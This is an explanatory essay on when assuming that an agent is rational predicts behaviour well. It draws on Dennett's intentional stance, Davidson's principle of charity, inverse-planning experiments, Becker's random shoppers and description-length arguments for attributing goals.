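# Assuming that agents are rational: when it is a simple model of behaviour and when it misleads

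## What does it mean to explain behaviour by assuming rationality?

People explain one another's behaviour by supposing that the other person has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If we assume that an agent is rational, we can predict what she will do from a few facts about what she believes and wants. We can also infer what she believes and wants from what she does. Economists do this when they infer preferences from purchases (the method of *revealed preference*), and so do engineers who program a machine to infer people's desires from their behaviour. The assumption is literally false of everyone, because people forget things, contradict themselves and give in to temptation, but it works well enough that most people never notice they are making it.

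In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a telephone call to Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The caller says he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her half of the conversation can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle.

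When the eavesdropper predicts that the caller will arrive with his boss and a bottle of wine, she assumes that he understood the request and means to honour it. She also assumes that he knows shops sell wine and roughly where to find one, and that he will get back into the car once he has the bottle. She checks none of this. She doesn't need to know his route or where he will brake to avoid a collision, which a Martian physicist in Dennett's story has to calculate. Her prediction can fail, because the shop may be shut or the boss may cancel, but it is probably right even though she has very little information.

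### Three stances and a recipe

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. A chemist does this in the laboratory, as does a cook predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This strategy fails when the clock is broken or in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium. The observer then has to use the physical stance.

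The third is the *intentional stance*, in which the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can rarely follow the program, but she can predict that it won't take her knight because doing so would lose it a rook a few moves later. Each stance after the physical one saves the observer work but adds an assumption. The design stance requires that the system is in working order, and the intentional stance requires that it acts more or less as a reasonable agent would.

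Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as rational and working out what it ought to believe and want, based on its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

The working rule for the second step is to credit the agent with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who was awake and watched a gun being loaded can't plausibly claim not to have known it was loaded. But nobody in a crowded room knows the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though anybody could count, because nobody cares. Dennett admits that the rule credits people with somewhat too much, since they forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which he says need a special explanation. A false belief starts with one error and is supported by many true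 beliefs. For example, a drinker who believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, truly, that he seems to see one, that he is sitting in a bar and that the stool is a yard away.

The observer works out desires in the same way, starting from wants that need no further reason (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain, perhaps company) and adding whatever the agent thinks will lead to them. Speech then adds detail that the observer could not get by watching, such as that a man wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy. But speech can also make a desire seem more specific than it was. Mrs Gardner, who asked for wine, may have had no preference about its colour until someone made her state one, which would then give her a reason to care.

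Dennett starts from the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward "as circumstances dictate". The ideal agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, but the observer only needs to assume that it reaches the few conclusions that matter for the action at hand. Dennett doesn't say in this essay how far to revise the ideal or in which direction, which is a gap in his account. The philosopher Stephen Stich, among others, has criticised the ideal as a guide to what people believe.

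We can explain an action by working back from it to a belief and a desire that together make it intelligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the version of this idea that the American philosopher Donald Davidson defended from 1963 onwards. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. In doing so, he also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. His belief and desire explain his movement as turning on the light, but they don't make it an intentional warning to the prowler. Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only if it caused it. People often have several good reasons for what they do and act on just one, so a reason that *would* justify an action may not be the one the person acted on.

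### Three things that "rational" can mean

Rationality covers several demands, and an observer may need to assume only some of them. One is consistency of choice. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* gives the standard example of inconsistent choice. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for any swap she prefers. If she starts with C, she pays to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. She now has what she started with, less three pence, and the same preferences would lead her to repeat the trades.

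Rationality also requires pursuing given goals effectively, which means choosing what one takes to be the best means to what one most wants, and then acting on that choice. A familiar failure is weakness of will, in which a person judges one course best but takes another. Ludwig notes that it is controversial whether the goals themselves can be rational or irrational. Dennett's method leans towards the view that they can, because it attributes to the agent the desires it ought to have.

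The remaining requirement is that beliefs fit the evidence. Wishful thinking violates this requirement, but an honest mistake need not. Ludwig mentions the logician Gottlob Frege, who failed to notice that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent. Nobody calls him irrational for that. Similarly, someone deceived by Descartes's evil demon could reason perfectly and still be wrong about almost everything around him.

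A person can be rational in one sense but not in another. A man with a persistent cough may believe it is nothing because he badly wants that to be true, whatever his doctor tells him. He books a walking holiday, ranks the hotels in a stable order and chooses the one that suits his plans best. His choices are consistent, and he pursues his goals well given what he believes, but his belief goes against the evidence. A smoker has the opposite problem when she accepts the evidence that cigarettes are harming her and judges it best to stop, but lights another.

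An observer's conclusions depend on which sense of rationality she assumes. If she assumes that the man with the cough is rational in every sense, she will conclude from the booking that he has good grounds for thinking he is well, and she will be mistaken. If she assumes only that he pursues his goals effectively, she can conclude only that he either thinks he is well or cares more about the holiday than about his health.

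### Charity and humanity

To work out how much rationality an observer must find in other people before she can interpret them, Davidson considered an extreme case, *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter knows neither the speaker's language nor his beliefs. Suppose a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai!" (the example comes from Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine). The word might mean "rabbit" and he has seen the animal correctly, or it might mean "cat" and he has mistaken the rabbit for a cat. The interpreter can't yet tell which, because what he says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes.

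Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically (coherence) and believes what she would believe about his surroundings if she were in his position (correspondence). These assumptions give her a rough idea of his beliefs, which she can use to start working out what his words mean. She can then use those meanings to correct her first guesses about his beliefs, and keep adjusting both.

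The argument for the principle of charity, which despite its name has nothing to do with kindness, is that without a good deal of coherence there would be no beliefs to interpret. Ludwig gives the example that to believe there is a gun in the desk drawer, one must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside, that desks are solid, and so on. Without enough of these beliefs, it is no longer clear that the person believes anything about a gun. On this view, an observer can identify irrationality only as a departure from a pattern that otherwise makes sense.

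The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the *principle of humanity*. According to a reference page from Lander University, the interpreter should begin by assuming that the other person's beliefs are related to reality much as her own are, mistakes included. Suppose the caller comes home with a bottle of alcohol-free wine whose label looks just like its neighbours'. An interpreter who attributed as many true beliefs to him as possible would have to say that he knew what he was buying and wanted it. An interpreter following Grandy would make the plainly better guess that he misread the label, since she might well have done the same in a hurry, with the boss waiting in the car.

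Grandy's criticism counts less clearly against Davidson. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, argues that it is sound against Quine's version of charity but misses Davidson's refined one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports him, since Davidson's interpreter does attribute beliefs she thinks false whenever what she knows of the speaker makes that more reasonable than the alternative. The remaining contrast is between two standards, what a person *ought* to believe in the circumstances and what one would believe oneself.

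In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore criticise both standards. They object to a strict form of the second, on which to ascribe a belief is to say that the other person is in the state that would normally make *me* say such-and-such. A three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction may correctly conclude that his father has beliefs about it that he himself could not express. On the strict account, the child has contradicted himself. Against the first standard, they argue that even if it is true by definition that beliefs are mostly true, people may instead have "shmeliefs", states that work exactly like beliefs but come with no such guarantee, so the definition cannot settle how often people are right.

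Interpretation has to rely partly on the resemblance between one person and another, which is a matter of fact. Ludwig doubts that Davidson's argument for correspondence succeeds, but he thinks interpretation is still possible without it, because interpreters can draw on what they know of their own psychology and on the fact that other people have similar bodies and live in similar places. This is close to Grandy's principle. When one person interprets another, it has a practical advantage over any ideal standard because it gives some idea of which mistakes to expect. It helps much less with a mind quite unlike the interpreter's own.

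### Policies, rewards and planners

Neither principle gives a rule for deciding how much of an action to attribute to what someone wants and how much to how well they pursue it. More formal terms make this division explicit. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. If R is the reward function, P the planner and π the policy, then P(R) = π.

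The caller is choosing between a bottle of red and a bottle of white at the same price, and he takes the red. His policy for this situation is simply to take the red. The obvious explanation is that red has a reward of 1 and white a reward of 0, and his planner picks whatever has the highest reward. But he could also prefer white, with the rewards reversed, and have a planner that picks the bottle nearest the till when he is rushed. If he is rushed and the red is nearest the till, this second *planner-reward pair* produces the same purchase.

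| | Reward for red | Reward for white | Planner | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes red, chooses well | 1 | 0 | take the highest reward | red |
| Likes white, in a rush | 0 | 1 | take the nearest bottle | red |

One way to choose between rival accounts is to prefer the simpler one, which requires a measure of simplicity. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to state a model and then to state the data given that model. Suppose the man buys a bottle on a hundred evenings, red on 97 of them. Listing the purchases one by one takes 100 bits, one for each evening. We could instead state the rule "he buys red" and then list the exceptions. It takes about 7 bits to say that there are three exceptions and about 17 more to say which evenings they were, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three evenings out of a hundred. The rule therefore gives a shorter description if stating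 it takes less than about 76 bits. A model that fits every purchase but takes pages to write down may have a longer total description than a crude one with a few misses. For a planner-reward pair, the bits needed to state the model are those for the planner plus those for the reward function.

An example from Dennett shows why a model's complexity matters. One could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. But the observer already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, and "it doesn't move" makes the same prediction in far fewer words.

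The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a given computer language, that outputs it. A million purchases that strictly alternate between red and white have very low complexity, since a one-line loop can print them all. A million purchases decided by coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole list. The complexity depends on the language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people measure description length in a code they have chosen.

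The two bottles also show the difference between using the rationality assumption to predict what someone will do and using it to find out what he believes and wants. Mrs Gardner can use either account of the caller to predict what will be on the table tonight, because both give red, but she needs to know which is right if she wants to buy him a bottle he will enjoy for his birthday. Dennett's recipe is for prediction, but he also defines belief in terms of it. On his view, to believe something just is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He accepts that two interpretations might do about equally well, but thinks the possibility negligible in practice for creatures as complicated as human beings. Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, compared rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the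 same temperatures without contradicting each other.

The comparison does not fit the wine, because Mrs Gardner would buy a red on one account and a white on the other, and no conversion removes that difference. More observation would help her here, since she could see what he buys when the white is nearest the till. But it may not always help. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that even an observer who predicted people perfectly could take them to be fully rational and not be wrong. Mistakes about what people want and mistakes about their competence can cancel out in a prediction. If she overrates his liking for red and underrates his haste, she may still predict correctly which bottle he will buy.

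## Why does the assumption predict behaviour so well?

Mrs Gardner can have a mistaken idea of the caller and still predict the right bottle, so a correct prediction does not by itself show that he is rational. The rationality assumption may work for other reasons. Natural selection and good design may produce agents that do roughly what they ought to do. People may also be good at reading one another as rational because they have had so much practice. Or the situation may leave so few options that even a foolish agent behaves predictably. These explanations could all be true at once, but they differ in how much of the assumption's success comes from the agent's own good sense.

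### Selection and design

A chess player who can't follow a computer's program can still narrow down its next move. Most positions offer many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If there are thirty legal moves and she guesses among the six good ones, she will be right about one time in six, rather than one in thirty. When only one move avoids disaster, she can be almost certain the computer will play it.

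A chess player can ignore how a computer program works when she predicts its moves, because its programmers revised it until it won games. They would have fixed or abandoned a version that kept giving away rooks. Two programs that search for moves in quite different ways will both leave her knight alone if taking it loses a rook. To predict either of them, she only has to look at the board and work out what a good move would be.

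Dennett gives the same kind of answer for people. Evolution has made them rational enough that treating them as rational is a "safe bet". He thinks this is true but "strikingly uninformative", because it doesn't explain how a brain produces sensible behaviour. He considers it beyond doubt that human behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But he warns against confusing this with the claim that the brain contains a separate state for each belief, built from parts as a sentence is built from words. He expects some version of that second claim to prove correct, but the predictions would work just as well if it were false.

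Predictions that ignore the mechanism are coarse. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the exact words of a politician's speech. But an observer may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. Dennett points out that a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market. What the broker wants determines the order but not the finger movements, so an observer who only needs to predict the order can ignore the movements.

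If selection and design explain why the assumption predicts behaviour so well, its predictions should get worse where selection and design have failed, and to some extent they do. When someone deceives himself, for example, assuming that he is rational gives no clear answer about what he believes. Dennett compares a person in this condition to a partly melted audio amplifier, which no longer matches any wiring diagram.

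Another of Dennett's examples suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and explained how to protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Nobody designed lightning, and natural selection didn't shape it. The electrician's rule works because it happens to summarise the physics well. So assuming that something is rational can predict its behaviour even if selection didn't make it rational.

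Selection also favours whatever works well enough, which may be far from rational. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which summarises Dennett's essay for readers interested in AI safety, questions his statement that evolution designed people to believe and want what they "ought" to. It suggests the weaker claim that systems under a lot of selection pressure are more likely to be coherent.

The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms in 1950. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes his argument that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. It may have become profitable by luck, by imitating other firms or by trial and error. An observer who assumed that surviving firms maximise their profits might predict many of them well, although no manager had calculated anything. But she would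 be wrong about a firm that had always made enough money with an inefficient method and never looked for a better one.

### Reading other people

People begin to expect efficient behaviour when they are infants. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported a habituation study, in which researchers show an infant the same event until she loses interest, then change something and measure how long she looks. If she looks for longer, they infer that the new event surprised her.

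The 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle made its usual jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the larger circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Infants in a control group, who had watched the circle jump with nothing in its way, showed no such difference. This makes it unlikely that infants just find jumping more interesting. If the infants had expected the circle to repeat its earlier movement, the straight path should have surprised them more, so the result suggests that they expected the circle to take the efficient route.

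The infants need not have thought that the circle wanted anything. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper from the same research group with evidence from 9-month-olds, argues that infants at first explain an action only by its goal and its surroundings. The paper contrasts two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives a goal, while "it wanted to be on the other side" describes the chicken's state of mind. On this account, children develop the second kind of explanation out of the first. An infant with only the first kind cannot allow for an agent that takes a long route because it is mistaken about where the barrier is.

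Later studies mostly support the finding about efficiency. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months could infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal when shown the other two. Much of this work comes from Gergely's own group, but the paper also cites consistent results from other researchers. Liu and Spelke (2016) asked whether infants' earliest understanding of agents centres on this assumption, and found that infants do expect agents to act as efficiently as possible.

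Baker and colleagues themselves studied adults. They proposed that people work out someone's goal by running a model of planning in reverse, and they tested whether such a model could reproduce people's judgements. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the agent moved. The term before it is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had that goal. The calculation uses *noisy rationality*, the assumption that the agent usually chooses better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is higher the less effort it takes to reach the goal that way. An agent with a high β almost always takes the best action, and one with a β of zero chooses at random.

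Suppose a wall with a gap stands between an agent and two possible goals, A and B. The agent needs 9 steps to reach A by going round the wall and 10 by going through the gap. To reach B, it needs 10 steps going round and 8 through the gap. We see it go round. If β is 0.5, an agent heading for A would do this 62% of the time and an agent heading for B 27% of the time. If both goals initially seemed equally likely, the probability that it is heading for A is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.27), or about 70%. If β is 2, the probability is about 98%, because such a reliable agent would hardly ever go round to reach B.

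In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through 99 versions of a simple maze like this one. The experimenters told them that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species and asked them to rate how likely each goal was partway through each journey. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two paths it would take from a new starting point.

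Baker and colleagues compared three planning models, which differed in the goals they allowed, with the simple heuristic that the agent is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Participants | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Goal with a stop on the way | Latest move only |
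|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new journey | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the heuristic scored 0.96 without any planning. The heuristic and the planning models made much the same predictions in most of the mazes. Their predictions differed when the alien's latest move fitted both A and B but the alien had earlier gone round a wall with a gap in it. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning models predicted, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings.

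The third experiment is better evidence for planning. People expected the alien to make a detour again if the detour had been long and the alien had passed through the same spot from several starting points. The model with a fixed goal always predicted the most direct route, and the model with changing goals predicted that the alien would keep changing its mind. Only the model that allowed for a stop on the way matched people's predictions. But this model had done badly in the second experiment, so no single model explains all the results. Assuming that an agent is rational doesn't predict much until we also say what kinds of goals it might have, and people seem to allow different kinds in different tasks.

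These experiments show how people interpret behaviour, not whether the behaviour is rational. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the paths gave participants no information about real agents. Baker and colleagues also mention that adults see intentions in simple moving shapes even when told not to. If people can't help treating a triangle as an agent, their treating each other as rational agents is only weak evidence that people are rational.

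The habit could still help to explain why the predictions succeed. Someone who has been interpreting other people since infancy has learned a lot about which goals are common and what people try to avoid. People also know that others expect them to act sensibly, which gives them a reason to do so. The caller buys the wine partly because he knows that Mrs Gardner is counting on it. But her expectation can influence him only if he can remember it and act on it, so he must already be rational to some extent.

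### Shoppers who choose at random

The predictions sometimes come true even if nobody is rational. Gary Becker gave the classic example in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). People buy less of something when its price rises, and economists usually explain this by assuming that each shopper chooses her favourite of the combinations of goods she can afford. Becker showed that average purchases would also fall if shoppers chose at random from the combinations they could afford.

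Suppose each shopper has £100 to spend on wine at £10 a bottle and cheese at £5 a piece, and the shop will sell her fractions of either. She spends a random share of her money on wine, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the rest on cheese, so the average share spent on wine is a half. Peck (2006) gives a general formula in which average demand for a good equals the average share of income spent on it, times income, divided by price. For wine this is ½ × £100 ÷ £10, or 5 bottles. Individual shoppers vary widely, but the average across 10,000 of them will almost always be between 4.9 and 5.1 bottles.

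Now the price of wine doubles to £20. The most wine anyone can buy falls from 10 bottles to 5, and the average falls to 2.5. This is partly because the shoppers are now poorer. To remove that effect, Becker gave them enough extra income to afford the old average purchase, which here means raising each budget to £150. On average, they still buy less wine than before and more cheese.

| | Price of wine | Budget | Average wine | Average cheese |
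|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £10 | £100 | 5 | 10 |
| Price rise, same budget | £20 | £100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Price rise, larger budget | £20 | £150 | 3.75 | 15 |

A rational shopper who always preferred to spend half her money on each good would produce the same table. Peck makes the general point that the random shoppers' average choices match those of a single consumer with well-behaved preferences and never violate the usual test of consistent choice. This holds however the spending shares are distributed, as long as they have an average.

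Individual shoppers can be inconsistent in ways we can't see in the average. One of them might buy 2 bottles of wine and 16 pieces of cheese before the price rise, and 6 bottles and 6 pieces afterwards, when she has a larger budget. She could have afforded either combination both times (6 and 6 would have cost her £90 before the rise, and 2 and 16 would have cost £120 after it), but she chose the one with more cheese the first time and the one with more wine the second.

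Becker also considered people at the opposite extreme, who buy whatever they bought last time. A shopper who used to buy 8 bottles and 4 pieces of cheese for £100 would now need £180 but has only £150, so she has to cut back. Someone who used to buy 2 bottles and 16 pieces can carry on as before. Average wine purchases fall because the heaviest wine buyers can no longer afford what they used to buy.

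The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker's argument explains how random shoppers respond to a price but not where the price comes from. In his view, prices settle at the right level because people learn from failed plans and make better ones. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think Becker tacitly assumed that somebody announces the prices, and they answer Kirzner with later work on markets in which traders set the prices themselves.

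In 1962, Vernon Smith showed that people trading in a *double auction*, where buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, soon reach prices close to those that economic theory predicts. His traders wanted to earn money or course credit. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped a program from buying a unit for more than it was worth to that program or selling one for less than it had cost. After a few rounds, prices followed much the same path as with human traders.

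Suppose, for example, that three buyers value a unit at £10, £8 and £6, and three sellers have costs of £3, £5 and £7. In theory the price should settle between £6 and £7. The first random trade could be at any price from £3 to £10. The buyer at £10 and the seller at £3 can accept the widest range of prices, so they are likely to trade early and leave. Once they have left, any trade must be at a price between £5 and £8. Prices converge because these traders leave, without anyone having to learn.

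Gode and Sunder described the market as a "partial substitute for individual rationality". It is only partial because their programs, although they choose randomly, never trade at a loss. An experimenter can enforce that rule in a laboratory, but elsewhere traders often have to follow it on their own, and someone who reliably avoids losses is already behaving rationally in one respect.

### Acting "as if" rational

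In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman gave a well-known reply to the complaint that nobody makes the calculations in economists' models. He argued that we can predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the equations of motion, measures the angles exactly by eye and solves everything instantly. The player does none of this, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots weren't close to the ones the equations give. Friedman concluded that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2009) states the same argument for shoppers, that they don't consciously maximise anything but we can explain their choices as if they did.

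The defence works well for billiards because skilled and random play would produce different results. Someone who hit the ball in random directions would rarely pot anything, so a long run of successful shots is strong evidence of skill, however the player manages it. The defence is much weaker for shoppers. If rational and random shoppers would both buy less wine on average when the price goes up, seeing them do so is no reason to favour either explanation. An economist who initially thought rationality three times as likely as random choice should still think so afterwards.

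Becker accepted this, writing in a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes that households behave as if they were rational but also as if they were irrational, and that the main evidence for the first claim supports the second equally well. He took this as a defence of standard economics, since its conclusions about markets would hold even if its account of individuals were wrong.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer apply Friedman's own criterion and draw the opposite lesson. Economists leave consumers' hair colour out of their models because it wouldn't improve predictions. If assuming rationality doesn't improve predictions either, economists should leave that out too. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, makes the same objection by asking why we shouldn't also assume that utility is purple.

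Economists use the assumption to judge whether people gain from trade, as well as to predict what they do. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer give the example of a man who would pay up to $5,000 for a car and a seller who would accept $4,000. If they agree on $4,500, each is $500 better off, but only if those limits reflect what the car is worth to them. If the buyer picked his limit at random, we can't tell from the sale whether he gained. Without the assumption, we could still predict how a price rise would affect car sales, but we couldn't conclude from the sales that people were getting what they wanted.

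Becker's result covers only part of what economists predict. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer acknowledge that the standard theory implies more than that demand falls as prices rise. It also covers, for example, how spending on luxuries changes as people get richer. Researchers can also check directly whether each person's choices are consistent. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and calls the "as if" defence "weak" in several ways.

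A budget also doesn't explain why the eavesdropper was right about the telephone call. The caller could have afforded almost anything in the shop, or he could have driven past it. If he chose at random, he would hardly ever arrive within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. Her correct prediction is therefore evidence that he understood the request and acted on it, whereas a wine merchant who correctly forecasts a drop in sales after a price rise has learned very little about any of his customers.

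## When is a rational agent the shorter description?

The wine merchant learned so little because rational and random shoppers would both have bought less. Rival models of behaviour more often differ both in how well they fit and in how complicated they are. Description length lets us trade one against the other, because it counts the bits for the model and the bits for its errors in a single total. Statisticians call this a *two-part code*. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which measures AI systems by how well they compress data, credits it to Rissanen, Barron and Grünwald and gives the usual formula:

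total length = L(model) + L(data | model), where L(data | model) ≈ −log₂ P(data | model)

The last expression connects code length to probability. Reporting that an event happened takes 0 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,024.

### A walk across town

Suppose a woman walks across a town and chooses one of four directions at each of 100 junctions. Each choice takes 2 bits to record, so a plain log of her walk takes 200 bits.

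We could instead say where she is going. If the map shows 1,024 places, naming one takes 10 bits. Suppose that stating the rule "take the shortest route" takes another 50 bits, and that the rule correctly predicts 95 of her 100 moves. At each junction, we then give the predicted direction a probability of 95% and divide the other 5% equally among the remaining three directions. Each correct prediction takes about 0.07 bits and each exception about 5.9, so the moves take about 37 bits in all. Adding the destination and the rule brings the total to about 97 bits, less than half the length of the log.

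This ignores the cost of encoding the error rate. Including it would add a few bits to each total below without changing their order.

Now suppose that she turns left whenever there is a fountain at the junction, and that stating this rule takes 15 bits. If the rule explains all five exceptions and leaves the correct predictions unchanged, no corrections are needed and the total falls to 75 bits. If it explains only two of the five, the remaining three still take about 24 bits and the total rises to about 99, so the description is shorter without the rule, even though the rule is correct about those two turns.

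Over ten such walks to the same place, with the same error rates, the weaker fountain rule saves about 124 bits in corrections and still takes only 15 bits to state.

| Description | Bits for the model | Total for 100 junctions | Total for 1,000 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every move | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Destination and shortest route | 60 | 97 | 426 |
| The same, plus a rule that explains two exceptions in five | 75 | 99 | 317 |
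| The same, plus a rule that explains every exception | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Whether a bias belongs in the model therefore depends on how regular it is, how many bits it takes to state and how much behaviour we have seen. The weaker rule becomes worth including after about 121 junctions. An observer can leave it out after one walk and include it after ten while using the same standard for a good explanation. She can't tell from the calculation whether turning left at fountains is a mistake or something the walker enjoys, because the rule takes 15 bits to state either way.

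A stated goal also lets us predict what the walker will do in new situations, which the log of her old moves does not. If the council closes a street, or she sets out from the station instead of her house, we can work out her new shortest route.

A single walk may not justify mentioning a goal, however. Her route might have been 60 junctions north and then 40 east, which we could state in perhaps 20 bits, while the destination and the shortest-route rule take 60. But if she sets out for the same place from four different parts of town, describing the four routes takes about 80 bits, while the destination and the rule still take 60.

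### Patterns with noise in them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also compared the lengths of descriptions to explain in what sense beliefs are real. His simplest example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the viewer sees five black bars. He printed six versions with different amounts of random noise. Sending any of them dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is only a little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer.

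If the noise flips one dot in a hundred, for example, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If it flips one in four, the list takes about 730 bits, so describing the bars still makes the whole description shorter. At one in two, the list takes the full 900 bits, and the rule for the bars only adds length. Dennett generated his noisiest picture with the same program as the others, but nobody could tell it from random dots. He concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

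He then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, since his pattern takes so little work that he can place more bets.

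The two-part code does not settle the argument, because Jones is counting effort as well as bits. A short rule can take a great deal of calculation to apply. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A chess-playing computer could in principle be built out of such cells. The rule would predict its next move perfectly, but only after someone had worked out the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats the pattern as a chess player just looks for a good move. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly. Dennett defends scientific simplifications in the same way, including the economist's perfectly rational agent with perfect information.

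Brown and Jones might also disagree about a person, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. In *True Believers* he had considered such ties negligible in practice, but here he calls them a "genuine and stable possibility". He also rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, because switching temperature scales never changes a prediction.

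Such a tie may be rarer than Dennett suggests. If Jones's errors take even slightly more bits per meal to record than Brown's, the difference in total bits grows each time Ella eats out. Two different interpretations can stay tied over many years only if they predict her equally well.

### When stating a goal shortens the message

In his 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for when to take the intentional stance. Learning what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let you describe future events in a shorter message. If it doesn't, thinking of it as a mind doesn't help you predict anything.

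For example, someone could toss a coin thirty times, get a random-looking sequence and claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Stating what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the claim doesn't make the description shorter.

Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that doesn't mention goals. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, as Dennett's lectern does. Yudkowsky thinks goals are most useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. How useful they are depends on the observer, because a powerful enough mind could model human brains as moving parts and would not need to treat people as agents.

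An observer usually has to infer the goal from the same behaviour that the goal is meant to explain. Yudkowsky describes this as using some of the evidence to work out that there is a goal, what it is and how well the mind pursues it. The remaining evidence should then be easier to predict, by enough to make an "epistemic profit". If we know only that the walker ended up at the library, saying that she wanted to go there doesn't shorten the description, because naming the library takes 10 bits whether we name it as her goal or as the place where she stopped. The saving comes from using the goal to predict her moves along the way and her later walks.

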